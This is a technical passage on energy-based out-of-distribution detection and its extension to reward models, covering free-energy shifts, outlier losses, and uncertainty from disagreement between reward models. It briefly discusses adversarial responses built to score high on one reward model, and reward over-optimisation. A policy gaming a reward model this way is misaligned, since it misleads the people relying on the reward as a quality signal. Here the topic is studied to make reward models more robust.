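E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

One detector flags inputs with high free energy as unlike the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that ordinary training tends to lower the free energy of familiar inputs, and that this detector works better than one based on label probabilities.

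The classification loss alone does not determine this energy. An input with outputs of 8, 1 and 0 has a free energy of −8.0, and one with outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0 has −1.7. Adding 7 to all three outputs of the second input leaves its label probabilities and loss unchanged but lowers its free energy to −8.7, so the detector would treat it as more familiar than the first. The detector therefore relies on the network not adding such constants, which the loss does not prevent.

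*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, notes that the energy gap may be poor without unfamiliar examples in training. The remedy proposed in 2020 adds the loss

average of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²,

which pushes familiar inputs below an energy of m_in and known outliers above m_out. These are negatives again, and the detector is reliable only for outliers resembling them.

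The free constant is a more serious obstacle in a reward model. The counterpart of the free energy is −log Z(x), where Z(x) sums over responses instead of labels. Adding c(x) to every reward for a prompt lowers −log Z(x) by c(x) and leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so the loss does not favor lower values on familiar prompts. A threshold on the energy of a single response fails for the same reason. If a response passes when its reward is above −1, adding 10 to all the rewards for one prompt would make every response with an original reward above −11 pass.

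Binary noise-contrastive estimation fixes the level at log(p_d/p_n), but this ratio doesn't measure familiarity, because text that is rare in both the data and the noise can have any ratio. The full log-probability, log π_ref − E − log Z, is a closer measure, although it mixes familiarity with quality. In the toy case, D has a probability of 0.008 under π*. A response as good as C but with a probability of 0.001 under π_ref would have a probability of 0.003 under π*, so a detector using this log-probability would flag it before D.

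### Low reward and low confidence

A low reward means that the model predicts the response is bad, while low confidence means that the reward could be far off in either direction. Suppose two reward models give response D rewards of −1 and −1.1, and give an unfamiliar response G rewards of 4 and −2. The models agree that D is bad, but their disagreement about G shows that its rewards are unreliable. A common cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation from the average, which gives D −1.1 and G −2, so G ranks below a response that both models rate as bad. This may not matter for choosing an answer, because C beats both. It does matter for choosing what annotators should compare next, because they should spend their time on G rather than on D, where the models already agree.

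Bukharin and colleagues checked how well disagreement between two reward models predicts quality. On ordinary responses from the initial policy, the correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise. On adversarial responses the correlation was −0.70. But those responses all score high on the first model (r₁) by design, so a large disagreement mostly means a low score from the second (r₂), and the correlation partly reflects the second model's ability to recognise bad text.

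Adversarial training labels unfamiliar responses as rejected without asking an annotator, so responses with low confidence get low reward. Bukharin and colleagues justify this by arguing that text far from expert responses is probably poor. Their argument is sound for gibberish and repeated prompts, but weaker for an unusual proof that is better than anything in the data. Requiring a low r₂ protects such a response only if the second model rates it accurately.

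*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) predicts a preference probability and a separate confidence for each comparison. Its loss has a single minimum, where the confidence is finite and the probability is below 1, unlike the pairwise loss on a comparison that the same response always wins. The paper presents this as a guarantee against over-optimisation, meaning preference probabilities approaching 1. The theorem covers only the outputs for one comparison at a time, so it does not limit the reward of a response that, like D, appears in no comparison.
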